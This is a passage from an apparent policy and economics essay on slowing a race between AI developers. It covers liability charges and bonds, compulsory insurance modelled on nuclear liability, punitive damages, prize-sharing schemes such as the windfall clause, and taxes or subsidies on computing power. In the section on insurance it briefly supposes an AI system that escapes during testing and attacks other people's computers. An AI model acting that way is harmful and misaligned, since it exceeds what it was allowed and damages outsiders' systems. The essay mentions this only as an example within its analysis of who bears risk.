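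Tan concedes that nobody could post 2*D* if *D* is the cost of global ruin. He therefore treats the rule as a target for severe but survivable disasters and as a direction to move in for worse ones, since even a charge below 2*D* raises the threshold. A certificate bond would be easier to post. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two players $10 trillion and has a probability of 1%. The charge on disaster would be $20 trillion, which no company has. The equivalent bond would be $200 billion, which is within the range of what the largest technology companies spend in a year.

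### Developers that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000. Its example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it should not, or spend too little on safety.

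In the two-developer example, a developer with assets of 8 treats any larger liability as 8. Restraint is an equilibrium because 8 is more than 5, but no court award can make it the only equilibrium.

The problem is less severe if a developer is liable only when it was careless. Suppose an accident would do harm of 100, and precautions that take effort worth 4 would cut its probability from 20% to 10%. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Precautions therefore cut its expected payment by 10% of its assets, and it takes them only if its assets are at least 40. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing, so precautions cut its expected payment by 20% of its assets, and assets of 20 are enough.

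*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds the opposite of Shavell's ranking if precautions cost money instead of effort. One reason is that a company at risk of bankruptcy might lose the money in a lawsuit anyway, so spending it on precautions seems cheap. AI safety work costs money for salaries and computing power, so Shavell's ranking may not apply to it.

Negligence has a bigger drawback in a race. Shavell notes that it lets people engage in a dangerous activity too often, because a careful person doesn't pay for the harm that remains. If a developer has taken every precaution a court would expect and its system is still only 80% safe, it pays nothing after a disaster, so its preemption threshold stays at 1.25. Negligence can therefore make developers race more carefully, but strict liability is better at making them hold back, unless the courts treat haste itself as negligent.

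### Why insurance has to be compulsory

Insurance can make a poor developer pay for harm beyond its assets, because the premium covers the full expected damages. But such a developer has little reason to buy it. If the person in Shavell's example insured for the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover damages they would never have to pay without insurance. In his model, people with low enough assets therefore buy no insurance, and people who don't mind risk never buy any.

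A law can compel developers to insure. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance improves the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and weakens it when they cannot. The same applies to racing. If both developers must insure against a liability of 21, an insurer that can tell who is racing charges a racer 4.2 and a restrained developer nothing, so holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. An insurer that cannot tell charges both the same premium, which leaves greed at 1 and fear at 4, the same as with no liability.

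The alternative is to require every developer to hold enough assets to cover its liability. This keeps the developer's own money at stake, but Shavell notes that such requirements can exclude small companies that are not dangerous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that theory favours asset requirements when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size of the accident.

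Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm, despite making policyholders less careful, if two conditions hold. First, something must distort companies' incentives even without insurance, such as a lack of assets, competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout. Second, insurers must be able and willing to correct the distortion, which depends on the type of policyholder, risk, insurer and market. Trout thinks insurance does the most good for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. A company whose product harms its buyers loses customers even without insurance, but the market does little to punish a company whose AI system escapes during testing and attacks other people's computers, because no customer has been harmed.

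For AI, Trout recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with one specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The law would forbid a developer to insure only with its own subsidiary, since the money would then never leave the company. A single insurer would pay for a disaster whichever developer caused it, so up to the limit of its policies it would count losses much as the planner does.

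The evidence for this is indirect. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found that companies with few assets do take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. But insurers have also charged too little to win customers and helped companies avoid liability through box-ticking. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

### The nuclear precedent

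The closest working example is the American system of liability for nuclear accidents, which Congress set up in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout's 2024 paper describes its main features and proposes the same ones for the developers of the most advanced AI:

- Liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.
- It is exclusive, meaning that one party bears all of it and victims need not work out which supplier was to blame.
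- It has an upper limit.
- Insurance is compulsory.

Liability for a nuclear accident is too large for any one insurer to cover, so insurers pool their money in American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this kind of cover. It sends engineers to inspect power plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A second insurer, a mutual owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and to the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes the insurers' role in this to their lack of competition. An insurer with a monopoly on compulsory cover can make unwelcome demands without losing customers and pay for safety research without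 helping a competitor.

The upper limit keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that it does not weaken deterrence as long as it is well above what the company could pay, because bankruptcy already limits liability. Trout also expects that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without leading to more precautions. Trout considers this reduction a drawback, but in a race it may be the purpose of the charge, since the planner wants the players to deploy later.

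American utilities were mostly regional monopolies when they built their reactors, so a utility that opened its plant a year late did not lose its customers to a faster one. The precedent therefore shows that insurers can make a dangerous industry more careful, but not that they can slow down companies competing for one prize. Nuclear insurance also relies on the government to cover some of the losses that private insurers cannot. If AI developers expected similar help, they would ignore the part of the damage the public was going to pay for.

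### When no court could award damages

Insurance does not help with disasters whose damages exceed any policy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company has no financial reason to reduce the risk of the system killing even more. If a disaster ended civilisation, there would be no court to award damages.

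In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for such disasters before they happen. He recommends that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. The aim is for developers to expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*.

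Suppose a system has a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no court could collect the damages afterwards. To recover that $1 billion through the smaller accident, which has a 1% chance of happening, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages to the $1 billion in compensation. Few companies could pay that either, so the proposal also needs insurance. A talk announcement from Harvard College (2026) describes Weil's framework as strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

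Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that the proposal fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a patch that stopped the $1 billion accidents would save a developer over $1 billion in expected damages and leave the 0.1% risk of catastrophe unchanged. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, and should be large only if the measures that prevent the accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. This is the right test, but a court would have to judge the link for a type of catastrophe that has never happened.

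Tan argues that a developer cannot rationally ignore a charge that applies only to survivable disasters, because it cannot tell in advance whether a disaster would be survivable. The developer can still discount the charge without knowing exact probabilities. If it believes that half of all disasters would leave nobody to collect, a charge of 20 deters it as much as a collectable charge of 10, and its preemption threshold is 3.75 instead of 6.25. A bond forfeited at deployment avoids this problem, because the custodian already has the money.

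### Who in the supply chain pays

Most companies that use AI buy access to a model that another company developed. Trout would make the developer alone liable for catastrophes, because the developer can usually prevent them most cheaply, and its advantage grows as models need less human direction. This rule would also avoid placing liability on small customers that could not pay.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines what happens when the developer becomes liable. In the model, one developer invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each of several firms. The firms can add safety measures of their own before they compete for customers. The incentive to invest in safety rises with the product of two numbers:

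(the highest price any customer would pay − unavoidable costs) × (accident costs that safety work can reduce).

Liability for accidents that the developer could prevent raises the second number, while liability for accidents that nobody can prevent lowers the first by making the whole business less profitable. Suppose the two numbers are 0.50 and 0.05, which gives a product of 0.025. A new liability that adds 0.02 to both the preventable and the unavoidable costs changes the product to 0.48 × 0.07, or about 0.034, so safety investment rises. A liability that adds 0.03 to the unavoidable costs and only 0.001 to the preventable ones changes it to 0.47 × 0.051, or about 0.024, so safety investment falls.

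If the regulator only moves an existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it, and investment and profits stay the same. On this account, who is legally liable matters less than the total liability, provided that everyone can pay.

The model has one developer and excludes catastrophic risk, so it does not show that liability would speed up a race. But it does give a reason to tie the charge to things developers can change and to check how much of the charge they can recover. If a racer could pass half of its expected charge on to customers, the liability in the two-developer example would have to be 10 instead of 5 to make restraint an equilibrium, and more than 40 instead of 20 to make it the only one.

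### What the law charges now

Voluntary agreements do not impose a charge. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties, so a company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation under tort law. Weil considers tort law poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. As adopted, it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can use it to claim for injury, damaged property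 and lost data, but a rival developer could not use it to recover its own losses. Other statutes and court rulings affect what a developer would pay, and they change quickly, so anyone designing a charge has to check them country by country.

Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on tort law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers gain from more capable systems while others bear most of the risk. But he accepts that liability cannot cover every way a developer might make a race worse. If a developer publishes technical details that help slower companies catch up, the leaders may respond by taking less care. Weil doubts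 that a court could or should hold the developer that published the details responsible for the harm that follows.

### Developers and states out of reach

A charge that binds only one player may not reduce the danger at all. In the two-developer example, suppose A's government imposes a liability of 21 on A, while B faces none. A holds back, and B races and wins the prize. The chance of disaster is still 20%, the same as when both raced, but B's payoff rises from 2 to 6 and A's falls from 2 to −2.

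Weil sees a similar problem if developers move to countries with weaker liability rules. Victims could still sue at home, but they would struggle to collect from a company with few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A country could also require foreign developers to post a bond before entering its market, so that victims could collect at least some of what they are owed. The bond requirement would only affect developers that want to sell in that country.

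Governments are harder to charge. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil argues that even without immunity, officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. This complicates Tan's proposal, because his model has a regulatory authority charging two sovereign states and assumes it has power over both. States could agree to deposit money with a custodian in a third country, but each would need a reason to sign the agreement and keep topping up the deposit, which is the cooperation problem the charge was supposed to solve.

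### When forfeiture is worth the price

Even a developer that is able and required to pay may decide that winning is worth the money. Tan says that if the follower gets nothing, losing the bond may be a "rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". With a bond of 4 and a prize of 50, deploying first is worth 33.

Whether this is a failure depends on where the prize comes from. If the technology creates 50 points of new value, the planner would also want to deploy it, since 50 is far above 6.25. In that case the charge has worked as intended, because the developer pays for the risk. But part of the gain from dominance comes at someone else's expense, and the double liability rule doesn't account for that loss.

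Suppose that for every point the leader wins, the follower loses half a point. The planner's threshold rises to 12.5, because half of the leader's gain is now the follower's loss. The preemption threshold without a charge falls to 0.83, because coming second has become worse. To make the two thresholds equal, the bond has to be 14 instead of 4, or the charge on disaster has to be 70 instead of 20.

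If the follower loses as much as the leader wins, the planner would never deploy, and no fixed bond is enough for every prize. With a prize of 50, the bond would have to exceed 79 to deter a player who expects the rival to deploy. The bond has to be larger than the prize because the player also wants to avoid a defeat. A regulator could instead block the deployment outright. Tan proposes combining liability with a guaranteed share of the prize for the follower, which reduces the gain from coming first.

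## Sharing the prize

A liability charge makes coming first less attractive. If the winner has to give the loser part of the prize, coming first is less attractive and coming second is also less bad. In the two-developer example, let the winner pay a fraction *S* of the prize to the developer that did not arrive first. A developer that races alone then expects 0.8 × 10(1 − *S*) − 2 = 6 − 8*S*, and one that holds back alone expects 8*S* − 2. Mutual restraint is still worth 5 and mutual racing 2, so

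greed = (6 − 8*S*) − 5 = 1 − 8*S*

fear = 2 − (8*S* − 2) = 4 − 8*S*.

Giving the loser 1/8 of the prize reduces greed to zero, which makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Fear reaches zero only at a share of 1/2, so making restraint the only equilibrium would require giving the loser more than the winner. Between 1/8 and 1/2 the game is a stag hunt, in which a larger share reduces the trust each developer needs to choose restraint.

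### Tan's critical share

In the timing game, Tan looks for the share at which players who expect each other to deploy will wait until the planner would deploy. Setting the preemption threshold equal to the planner's threshold gives

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π) = (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π.

Cancelling π and solving for *S* gives the critical share:

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

In the deployment example this is 2 / (1 + 4) = 0.4. The preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 1 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25, the same as the planner's. The survival threshold is now 3 / (0.6 × 0.8), which is also 6.25.

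All three thresholds always meet at the critical share. The leader's and follower's payoffs add up to zero at the planner's threshold and are equal at the preemption threshold. If both conditions hold, each payoff is zero, so the leader breaks even, which is the definition of the survival threshold. The suicide region therefore disappears. Under the double liability rule, by contrast, players who expect each other to deploy may still deploy at an expected loss.

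Sharing has another advantage over a charge paid to a regulator. Unlike the right charge, the critical share does not depend on how likely each player thinks its rival is to deploy. At a prize of 6.25, leading, following and leaving the technology undeployed are all worth 0, so a player's beliefs about its rival make no difference.

The critical share grows with the shared loss, but it never reaches a half:

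| Shared loss | Critical share | Threshold at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 11.25 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 51.25 |

The leader keeps slightly more than half because only the leader pays the investment cost. At a prize of 6.25, the expected prize is 5, of which the leader gets 3 and the follower 2. The difference of 1 equals the investment cost. As the shared loss grows, the planner waits for a larger prize, and the investment cost becomes a smaller fraction of it.

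With more players, the winner has to give away more of the prize. Applying the same reasoning to *n* players gives each loser a share of (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + *n*(1 − π)*D*). With three players, each loser gets 29% and the winner keeps 43%. With six, each loser gets 15% and the winner keeps 23%. The agreement would also need a fixed list of beneficiaries. Otherwise, companies with no hope of winning could enter the race just to collect a loser's share.

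### When losing pays too well

If the share is above the critical level, both players want the deployment to happen, but each would rather the other did it. Suppose the prize is 10, so that deployment is worth 3 to the two players together. With a share of one half, leading is worth 0.8 × 5 − 2 − 1 = 1. Following is worth 2, because only the leader pays the 1 to deploy.

Game theorists call this a war of attrition. If the players cannot agree who should go first, each may deploy at a random time, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between deploying and waiting. Suppose they discount future payoffs at 5% a year, and neither the prize nor the chance of safe deployment changes. Waiting a year then costs a player 5% of the payoff from leading. In return, the player has a chance of gaining the difference between following and leading. The resulting delays are:

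| Share | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.8 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.45 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 years |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 years |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 130 years |

Above a share of 0.625, leading is a loss and nobody deploys. There are also equilibria in which one player deploys immediately and the other waits, but each would prefer to be the one who waits.

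Tan recommends a share above *S*\* as a safety margin, while acknowledging that it delays deployment longer than the planner would choose. Nobody can observe the shared loss or the true chance of safe deployment. Delay causes a finite loss that the world can make up later, while premature deployment could be ruinous. This is a good argument for setting the share slightly above *S*\*, but it holds only if nobody outside the agreement can deploy. If a third developer is a year behind and hasn't signed the agreement, a ten-year stalemate would let it deploy first and take the prize.

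A small excess is also hard to achieve, because the preemption threshold rises steeply as the share approaches a half. Raising the share from 0.40 to 0.45 doubles the threshold from 6.25 to 12.5.

The players could avoid the problem by splitting the investment cost equally as well as the prize. Each then expects (0.8*V* − 1)/2 − 2, whoever deploys. This is half of the planner's total, so both want to deploy exactly when the planner does, and neither gains by going first or by waiting for the other. They don't have to calculate a critical share, as long as a disaster would hurt both equally. But they would need to inspect each other's accounts, and the arrangement amounts to a joint venture.

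### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize from AI is a contract that companies would sign before anyone has won. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of their profits if these ever become enormous, which they define as roughly 1% of the world's economic output or more. They offer a schedule as an illustration:

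| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. A company that earned 2% of world output would donate about 10% of its profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so the company would have owed nothing.

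O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI and cushion people who lose their jobs to it. Their proposal has two weaknesses as a way to slow a race. First, the money goes to good causes rather than to the losing company. A payment to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by lowering the winner's payoff and raising the loser's, while a donation only lowers the winner's. (If both companies care about the cause, the donation benefits them equally, so that benefit doesn't change the gap.) In the deployment example, donating 40% of the prize raises the preemption threshold only to 2.08. To raise it to 6.25, the winner would have to donate 80%, twice the critical share.

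The second weakness is that the donations are too small. Under the illustrative schedule, a company would donate 40% of its total profits only if those profits equaled about a third of world output, and its donations could never reach 80% of profits. A clause meant to slow a race would need a much steeper schedule.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* takes the race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader cuts its safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking, and adds a pledge to donate part of the prize. In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2, the enmity was 1 and the leader's safety level was only 0.2. Suppose every company values a donated prize at 60% of what it would be worth to keep. By the paper's formulas, a pledge of 87% of the prize then lets the leader develop with complete safety and still win. The leader gives away most of the prize, but its expected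 payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.65 because complete safety guarantees that there will be a prize. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.52.

Even companies that care little about charity might sign. In this example, the leader gains from the best available pledge as long as it values what it donates at more than 17% of what keeping it would be worth. Companies that sign before they know their positions gain more when there are more competitors, because the race would otherwise be more dangerous. With µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, two companies would need to value donations at about 60% to pledge the whole prize, but five would need only about 33%.

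O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company will be less willing to sign the clause once it has a clear prospect of a windfall, but in the formal model, agreement is often easier to reach once companies know their positions in the race. The difference comes from how close the race is. A leader with a rival just behind it gains safety from the clause, but one whose lead is at least as large as the enmity is already completely safe in the model, so the clause only costs it money.

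Companies that have not signed could also attract investors away from signatories. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate non-voting shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on profits. The formal model avoids the problem by having the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. No company then loses by signing first, but any company can block the agreement by refusing to sign.

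A company's expected cost depends mostly on how likely it thinks it is to win. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 would have an expected cost of about $650 million in today's value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. With a 20% chance, the cost would be $13 billion.

### Profit caps and stakes in rivals

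The windfall clause is still only a proposal, but OpenAI used to have something similar, a limit on investors' returns. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) explains that Microsoft was promised a share of OpenAI's future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, new investors provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company without such caps. OpenAI did so in October 2025. A company can therefore drop a commitment to share long before the windfall arrives because it needs money to stay in the race.

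The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, now owns about a quarter of the company. Like a windfall clause, this reserves part of the prize for the public but gives rivals nothing. Microsoft, which also develops AI, owns 27% (Fortune, 2026), so its stake comes closer to sharing between competitors. Under an older term, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, just when the prize became most valuable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who traced the term's wording, reported that it appeared to end in April 2026. Microsoft's stake reduces its loss if OpenAI wins, but does nothing for OpenAI if Microsoft wins.

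It would be better for the players to hold stakes in each other, but this works differently from sharing the prize because shareholders also bear costs. If each player in the deployment example owned 40% of the other, the leader would expect 0.6 × (0.8*V* − 1) − 2 and the follower 0.4 × (0.8*V* − 1) − 2. Leading is still better than following whenever 0.8*V* is more than 1, so the preemption threshold stays at 1.25. But with a prize of 3, going first gains a player only 0.28 instead of 1.4, and the survival threshold rises from 3.75 to 5.4. Cross-shareholding therefore makes mutual waiting easier to sustain, but it removes the motive to preempt only when each player owns half of the other.

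Stakes of that size would be hard to acquire. O'Keefe and colleagues note that companies commonly defend themselves against anyone who buys as little as 10 to 15% of their shares.

### Pledges to stop and assist

A developer can also promise to leave the race. In its 2018 charter (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents), OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

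Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI (2026) says in its public policy agenda of June 2026 that five principles guide its work. Competitors therefore no longer seem able to rely on OpenAI's pledge to step aside.

Such a pledge would allow the leader to slow down, because the runner-up would no longer be trying to overtake. But the published terms did not specify what OpenAI would receive for stopping. If the company that steps aside gets nothing, companies will race to be the first with a better-than-even chance of success, with as much reason to hurry as before. Guaranteeing a share to the company that steps aside would give them less reason to hurry.

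Another difficulty is that the company making the pledge judges whether the leader is safe enough to deserve help. Tan's saviour premium exists because developers tend to think they are safer than their rivals, so the company that has to stop might never consider the condition met. An independent assessor would help.

### Sharing between states

Tan describes the windfall clause as a treaty because the players in the model are states. Benefit-sharing treaties for AGI are still proposals. National taxes cannot replace them because they mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. If the United States taxed an American winner at 50%, China's payoff from coming second would change little.

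Because there is no world government to enforce a sharing agreement between states, Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary matchmaker that arranges for competitors to share computing power and data. The matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up and spends it on safety research. If competitors bypass the matchmaker, it can exclude them from future deals.

Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation will easily cover the fee, which may not be true when the shared loss is large. Suppose the chance of safe deployment is 0.8, the safety learning rate is 0.2 a year and the prize grows by 10% a year. With a shared loss of 10, his formulas imply that two equal players gain from a deal only if the prize is above 4. The original suicide region ends at a prize of 3.75, so they would refuse to take part anywhere in it. The scheme would also backfire if too much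 of the safety research helped developers build more capable systems.

### Can the players divide the prize?

The calculations so far treat the prize as money. If the prize is decisive military superiority, a state cannot hand over 40% of it and still be decisively superior.

One reply is that the winner could compensate the loser in some other form, such as income or access to the technology. The compensation would have to be larger, though, because it must make up for the harm of defeat before it counts as a share of the gains. In the previous section's case where the follower loses half a point for every point the leader wins, the critical share is 70% instead of 40%. If the follower loses a full point for every point the leader wins, there is no net gain to divide, and no compensation can make both of them better off than if neither had deployed.

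The alternative is to prevent anyone from gaining superiority. States could develop and control the technology through a joint project, which would divide the power as well as the income. Publishing capabilities openly would also weaken the winner's dominance, but it would help everyone develop the technology faster.

### Will the winner still pay?

Once a player has won safely, it gains nothing more by paying the loser. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and could use its money and technology to defeat or corrupt the courts. They recommend choosing courts with a wide reach, giving the recipients an ownership stake in advance, and letting the recipients use any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. They add that sharing would itself reduce the company's power, but only mildly.

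These measures may be enough for a company under a functioning government. They are much weaker against a state that has won military dominance, or a company that no government can control, because either could ignore both contracts and shareholders' rights. Only joint control of the technology from the beginning avoids relying on the winner's goodwill.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* calls the pledge credible because companies that learn their positions during the race would rarely want to scrap it. This shows that the clause could last until the race ends, but not that the winner would pay afterwards, which the paper treats as the larger concern.

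Doubt about payment reduces the effect of a promise even if the winner does pay. If both players think there is a 50% chance that the winner will pay, a promised share of 0.4 has the same effect as a certain share of 0.2, and the preemption threshold is 2.08 instead of 6.25. Promising a share of 0.8 would restore the effect of a certain 0.4. But if the players put the chance of payment below 40%, even a promise of the entire prize has less effect than a certain share of 0.4.

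### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to share profits can look like a cartel, and the concern is reasonable. A company that gets a large part of its rival's profits has less reason to win customers with better or cheaper products. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a fund with significant, actively managed stakes in several competing AI companies could attract antitrust scrutiny. They see less of a problem with joint donations, since the US Federal Trade Commission has acknowledged that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition.

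A donation is easier to defend legally, but a payment to the loser does twice as much to slow the race. One compromise is to share only profits above a very high threshold, as the windfall clause does, so that companies keep competing for ordinary business. Even then, companies that want to pay each other would be wise to get approval from the competition authorities first, and may need a legal exemption.

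### Combining a share with a charge

A designer who cannot arrange the full share can make up the difference with liability. If the leader pays *K* after a disaster and the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, the preemption threshold is (*I* + (1 − π)*K*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π). Setting this equal to the planner's threshold gives the charge needed:

*K* = [(1 − 2*S*)(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) − *I*] / (1 − π).

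This simplifies to *K* = 2*D*(1 − *S*/*S*\*). The charge starts at Tan's 2*D* when there is no sharing and falls in a straight line to zero at the critical share. In the deployment example:

| Share | Charge after a disaster | Equivalent bond for uncertified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A share of 0.2 halves the charge, and it would remove more than 40% of the charge however large the shared loss was, because the critical share is always below a half. It also makes a mistake about the players' expectations matter less, since the right charge is then between 5 and 10 instead of between 10 and 20.

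In the two-developer example, giving the loser a quarter of the prize reduces fear from 4 to 2. An expected charge of just over 2 then makes mutual restraint the only equilibrium, so the loser no longer has to receive more than the winner.

A charge fails if the developer cannot pay after a disaster, while a share fails if the winner refuses to pay after a success. A custodian could guard against both failures by holding a single bond and returning it only after the winner has deployed safely and paid the loser. But the bond would have to be larger than the amount the winner owes. With a prize of 50 and a share of 0.2, the winner owes 10, so it would do better to forfeit a bond of 2 than to pay.

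## Charging for speed and setting a common pace

A government can also charge developers for speed, pay them for safety, or limit how fast anyone may go. These measures apply during the race, whereas liability takes effect after a disaster and prize-sharing after a success.

### A charge on racing itself

In the two-developer example, if the regulator always notices racing, a charge on racing has to reach 1 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium and exceed 4 to make it the only one. If the regulator catches only a quarter of the developers that race, these thresholds rise to 4 and 16.

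Liability is calculated the same way, but with the chance of disaster in place of the chance of detection. The chance of disaster is 20%, which is why the liability figures were 5 and 20. A charge on racing can be smaller than liability if the regulator catches more than 20% of racers. The charge also comes due while the developer is still in business.

| | Charge on racing | Liability |
|---|---|---|
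| What triggers payment | Going too fast | A disaster |
| What somebody has to observe | Each developer's conduct | The harm and who caused it |
| What the regulator has to estimate | How much risk speed adds | How much harm a disaster does |
| When the developer has to be solvent | During the race | After the disaster |

A charge on racing helps with developers that have few assets. If a developer has assets of 8, no liability can make it hold back against a rival that races, but a charge of 8 on racing can, provided the regulator catches more than half of all racers.

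Mistakes do more harm under a charge on conduct, because a regulator may fine a developer that did nothing wrong. Suppose the regulator catches 25% of racers but also wrongly fines 5% of developers that hold back. Racing then raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points. The charges therefore have to be 5 and more than 20, and some innocent developers pay them.

### Paying for safety

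A regulator could instead pay developers to hold back. The payments would have to be as large as the charges. But to make restraint the only equilibrium, the regulator has to pay both developers, more than 8 in total, whereas a charge that works is never collected because both developers hold back.

A subsidy for safety research has a different effect, because it makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive. Suppose a subsidy halves the chance of disaster in the two-developer example:

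| Shared loss | Chance of disaster | Greed | Fear | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1 | 4 | Mutual racing, worth 2 each |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 4.5 | Mutual racing, worth 3.5 each |
| 20 | 20% | −1 | 4 | Mutual restraint, worth 5 each, or mutual racing, worth 0 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 4.5 | Mutual racing, worth 2.5 each |

With a shared loss of 10, the developers race with or without the subsidy, so they benefit from the lower risk. With a shared loss of 20, the subsidy helps if they were already racing, but if they trusted each other and were holding back, it starts a race and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10%.

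### The price of computing power

It is hard to subsidise computing power for safety alone, since a company can use the same chips to build a more capable system. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its performance and safety are

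performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)<sup>β</sup>

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)<sup>α</sup> × performance<sup>−θ</sup>.

Safety here means the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The number θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

Suppose that chips become cheaper and every company uses four times as much computing power for both purposes. If α and β are both 0.5, performance doubles. With θ at 0.5, a company that was 80% safe becomes 85% safe. With θ at 1.5, it becomes 74% safe, because the extra safety work does not keep up with the extra capability. In general, multiplying both uses by *c* multiplies safety by *c*<sup>α − θβ</sup>. For identical companies, more expensive computing power therefore makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous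 if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between performance and safety is more likely, which would favour taxing chips over subsidising them, but they do not measure θ.

They also examined subsidies to a single company. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company has plenty of computing power left for safety. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the favoured company speeds up and its rivals neglect safety to stay in the race. In one of their examples with a strong trade-off, halving one company's price made the outcome less safe whichever company got the discount.

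Giving the discount to the more cautious company is not reliably better. A reckless company that falls behind will sacrifice more safety to catch up than a cautious one would, so it can be safer to put the reckless company ahead. But if a company thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise that company's competitor.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them. The result about very large subsidies also assumes the prize is fixed. A company that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up. A government that followed this advice would be choosing the winner, which makes sense only if it trusts that company with the prize.

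### When slowing down costs useful speed

A charge on speed can also delay a beneficial technology. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulation helps and when it does more harm than good. In its model, two teams work through a series of rounds, share a small benefit in each round, and compete for a large prize at the end. Precautions reduce a safe team's payoff. An unsafe team works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned. A team can be safe in every round, be unsafe in every round, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Over time, teams tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

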